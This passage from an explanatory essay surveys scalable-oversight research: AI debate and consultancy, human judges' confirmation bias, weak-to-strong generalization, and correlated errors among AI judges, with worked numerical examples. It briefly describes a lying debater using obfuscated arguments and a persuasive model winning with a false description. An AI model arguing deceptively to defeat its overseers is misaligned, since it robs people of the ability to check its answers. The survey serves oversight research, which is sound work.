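Debate made those judges more accurate, although an earlier study on the same kind of question had found no significant benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists some likely reasons for the difference. In the later study, the debates were longer, and the judges could ask questions but couldn't read the story at all, while judges in the earlier study could read it for a short time. The paper also describes a weakness called *obfuscated arguments*, in which a liar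 makes an argument too long and complicated for the honest player to refute briefly.

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) returned to debates about images. They took four small vision-language models and found the questions on which any two disagreed. Each model described the picture and defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge, a larger language model, read the descriptions and arguments but never saw the picture.

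When the best of the four models disagreed with another, its own answer was right 55.0% of the time, and the judge was right 60.5% of the time after a debate. Letting the judge question a single model instead, a method called *consultancy*, gave 59.9%. The gain was much larger for the weakest model, from 30.7% to 59.3%, but much of that could come from the judge siding with its stronger opponents. Debate could make the results worse when one debater was far more accurate than the other.

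Single models, except for the best one, also persuaded the judge much more often than they were right. In debates, a model's success in persuading the judge followed its accuracy more closely. This is an advantage of debate, even if the gain over the best model was modest.

This method can't correct a shared error, because the debate starts only if the two models disagree. If both mistake the convertible painted on a van for a real car, they give the same answer and the judge never learns that it is a painting. A judge who can't see the image also can't carry out any of the checks described above. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description could win, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

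Assigning the debaters opposite answers would at least start a debate, but the debater given the correct answer would have to find evidence for something it had misperceived. Stronger debaters might find that evidence, but they could also be harder to oversee. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but that the rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

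### Judges who already have an answer in mind

In practice, people often know a model's answer before they check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies of this situation using difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions and then discussed them with a language model. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, a large improvement but still below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of the model's answers.

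Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for *both* answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. When the model was wrong, however, the people who had read both sides were right more often. This is encouraging because oversight is meant to catch those errors, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

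People reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from different replies, or did both. Catching contradictions wouldn't work against a model that makes the same perceptual error however people phrase the question.

In the second study, 106 people had more time and could use outside sources. Each answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's reasoning and then researching online for about 20 minutes per question. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up when checking its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people who researched without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study.

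The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any one of its claims. This study didn't repeat the first study's test of showing arguments for both sides, so it can't confirm the benefit seen there.

All of these questions were in text, and most participants began with little idea of the answer. An illusion could be harder to judge, because the judge begins with a firm but wrong belief. If the model gives the same answer, the judge has even less reason to look for evidence against it. But measuring with a ruler gives a much clearer result than reading about contract law for 20 minutes.

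### When a model copies its supervisor's mistakes

Judges also provide labels for training, and a model that learns from those labels may become better than the judge or simply learn the judge's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by having a small language model label examples and training a much larger one on its labels. They measured success by

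share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the large model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when trained by the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. On a task closer to ordinary RLHF, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

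The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they repeated some errors. When the supervisor was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. But larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, and the reward for confidence reduced copying further. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors under some improved training methods, though not under the basic one.

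Burns and colleagues suspect that much depends on how easy the errors are to learn, and their first experiments supported this. Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of line drawings are wrong. If the errors are random, a student that learns a general rule will mostly ignore them, because no rule predicts them. If the errors all come from the Müller-Lyer illusion, the rule "the line with open fins is longer" predicts every one.

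Human mistakes may also be easier for a model to copy than another model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. This concern already applies to illusions, since some vision-language models can report how a figure looks to people.

In the one image test that Burns and colleagues mention, a stronger vision model learned from labels produced by AlexNet, an old image classifier, and ended up much more accurate than AlexNet. AlexNet's errors may have little in common with human illusions, so this result is weak evidence about human supervisors.

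Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, later repeated the language experiments with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students gained more when their errors differed from the supervisor's, though this relationship was weaker after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the same student model could answer after training on correct labels, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 72% of the time. The student could therefore often overcome bad labels when it had the relevant knowledge. It would have less to draw on for an illusion that also misled it.

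### AI judges as a second pair of eyes

An AI judge could help catch human errors if it made different ones. Goel and colleagues adapted error consistency to measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. Their measure, CAPA, keeps the formula for κ but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probabilities models give to each option.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and both get the same 80 right. Error consistency is 1 whatever they answer on the other 20. CAPA is 1 if they always choose the same wrong option. If they always choose different ones, they agree on 80% of the questions, while independent models would agree on

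0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 65%.

CAPA is then (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. The difference matters for oversight because a judge that makes a different mistake will still detect that something is wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike.

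*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection of models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared many.

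As a result, an AI judge tends to overrate models that are weaker than itself and underrate stronger ones. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and marks a reply correct if it matches its own answer. A perfect model scores 80%. A weaker model answers 70 questions correctly and misses the other 30, including all 20 that the judge gets wrong. If it repeats the judge's wrong answer on 12 of those 20, it scores 82%, ahead of the perfect model.

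A panel of judges is useful only to the extent that their errors differ. If n judges are equally reliable and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With ρ = 0.5, fifteen judges are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. In the test of Colombian law, where a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that improvements must come from better models or from outside evidence, not from consensus.

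An adviser that shares the judge's errors can do more harm than one that is wrong equally often in other ways. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument for models that receive answers from other systems. Suppose two advisers are each wrong on 20% of questions, and a judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers it was already inclined to give but only 10% of others. The judge would accept a wrong answer on 12% of questions from an adviser that shares its errors, and on 2% from an adviser that makes different errors.

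These studies all used text, so they don't show how often AI judges would share people's visual errors. The illusion experiments suggest that this depends on the picture. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never gave the illusion answer when asked for the physical facts of a famous figure, so it could correct many human labels for such figures. But on the unfamiliar figure with eleven dots, the models that Watanabe and colleagues tested made much the same error as people.

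The most accurate AI judge isn't always the best at finding bad labels. Suppose people mislabel 50 of 1,000 images, each with a two-option question. Judge A is 98% accurate, but all 20 of its errors are on those 50 images. Judge B is only 90% accurate, but its errors are unrelated to the human ones.

| | Wrong labels it disagrees with | Correct labels it disagrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 30 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
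| Judge B | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 |

Judge B finds 50% more wrong labels, but reviewers have to check 140 images instead of 30. That could be worthwhile if each check takes a few seconds with a ruler.
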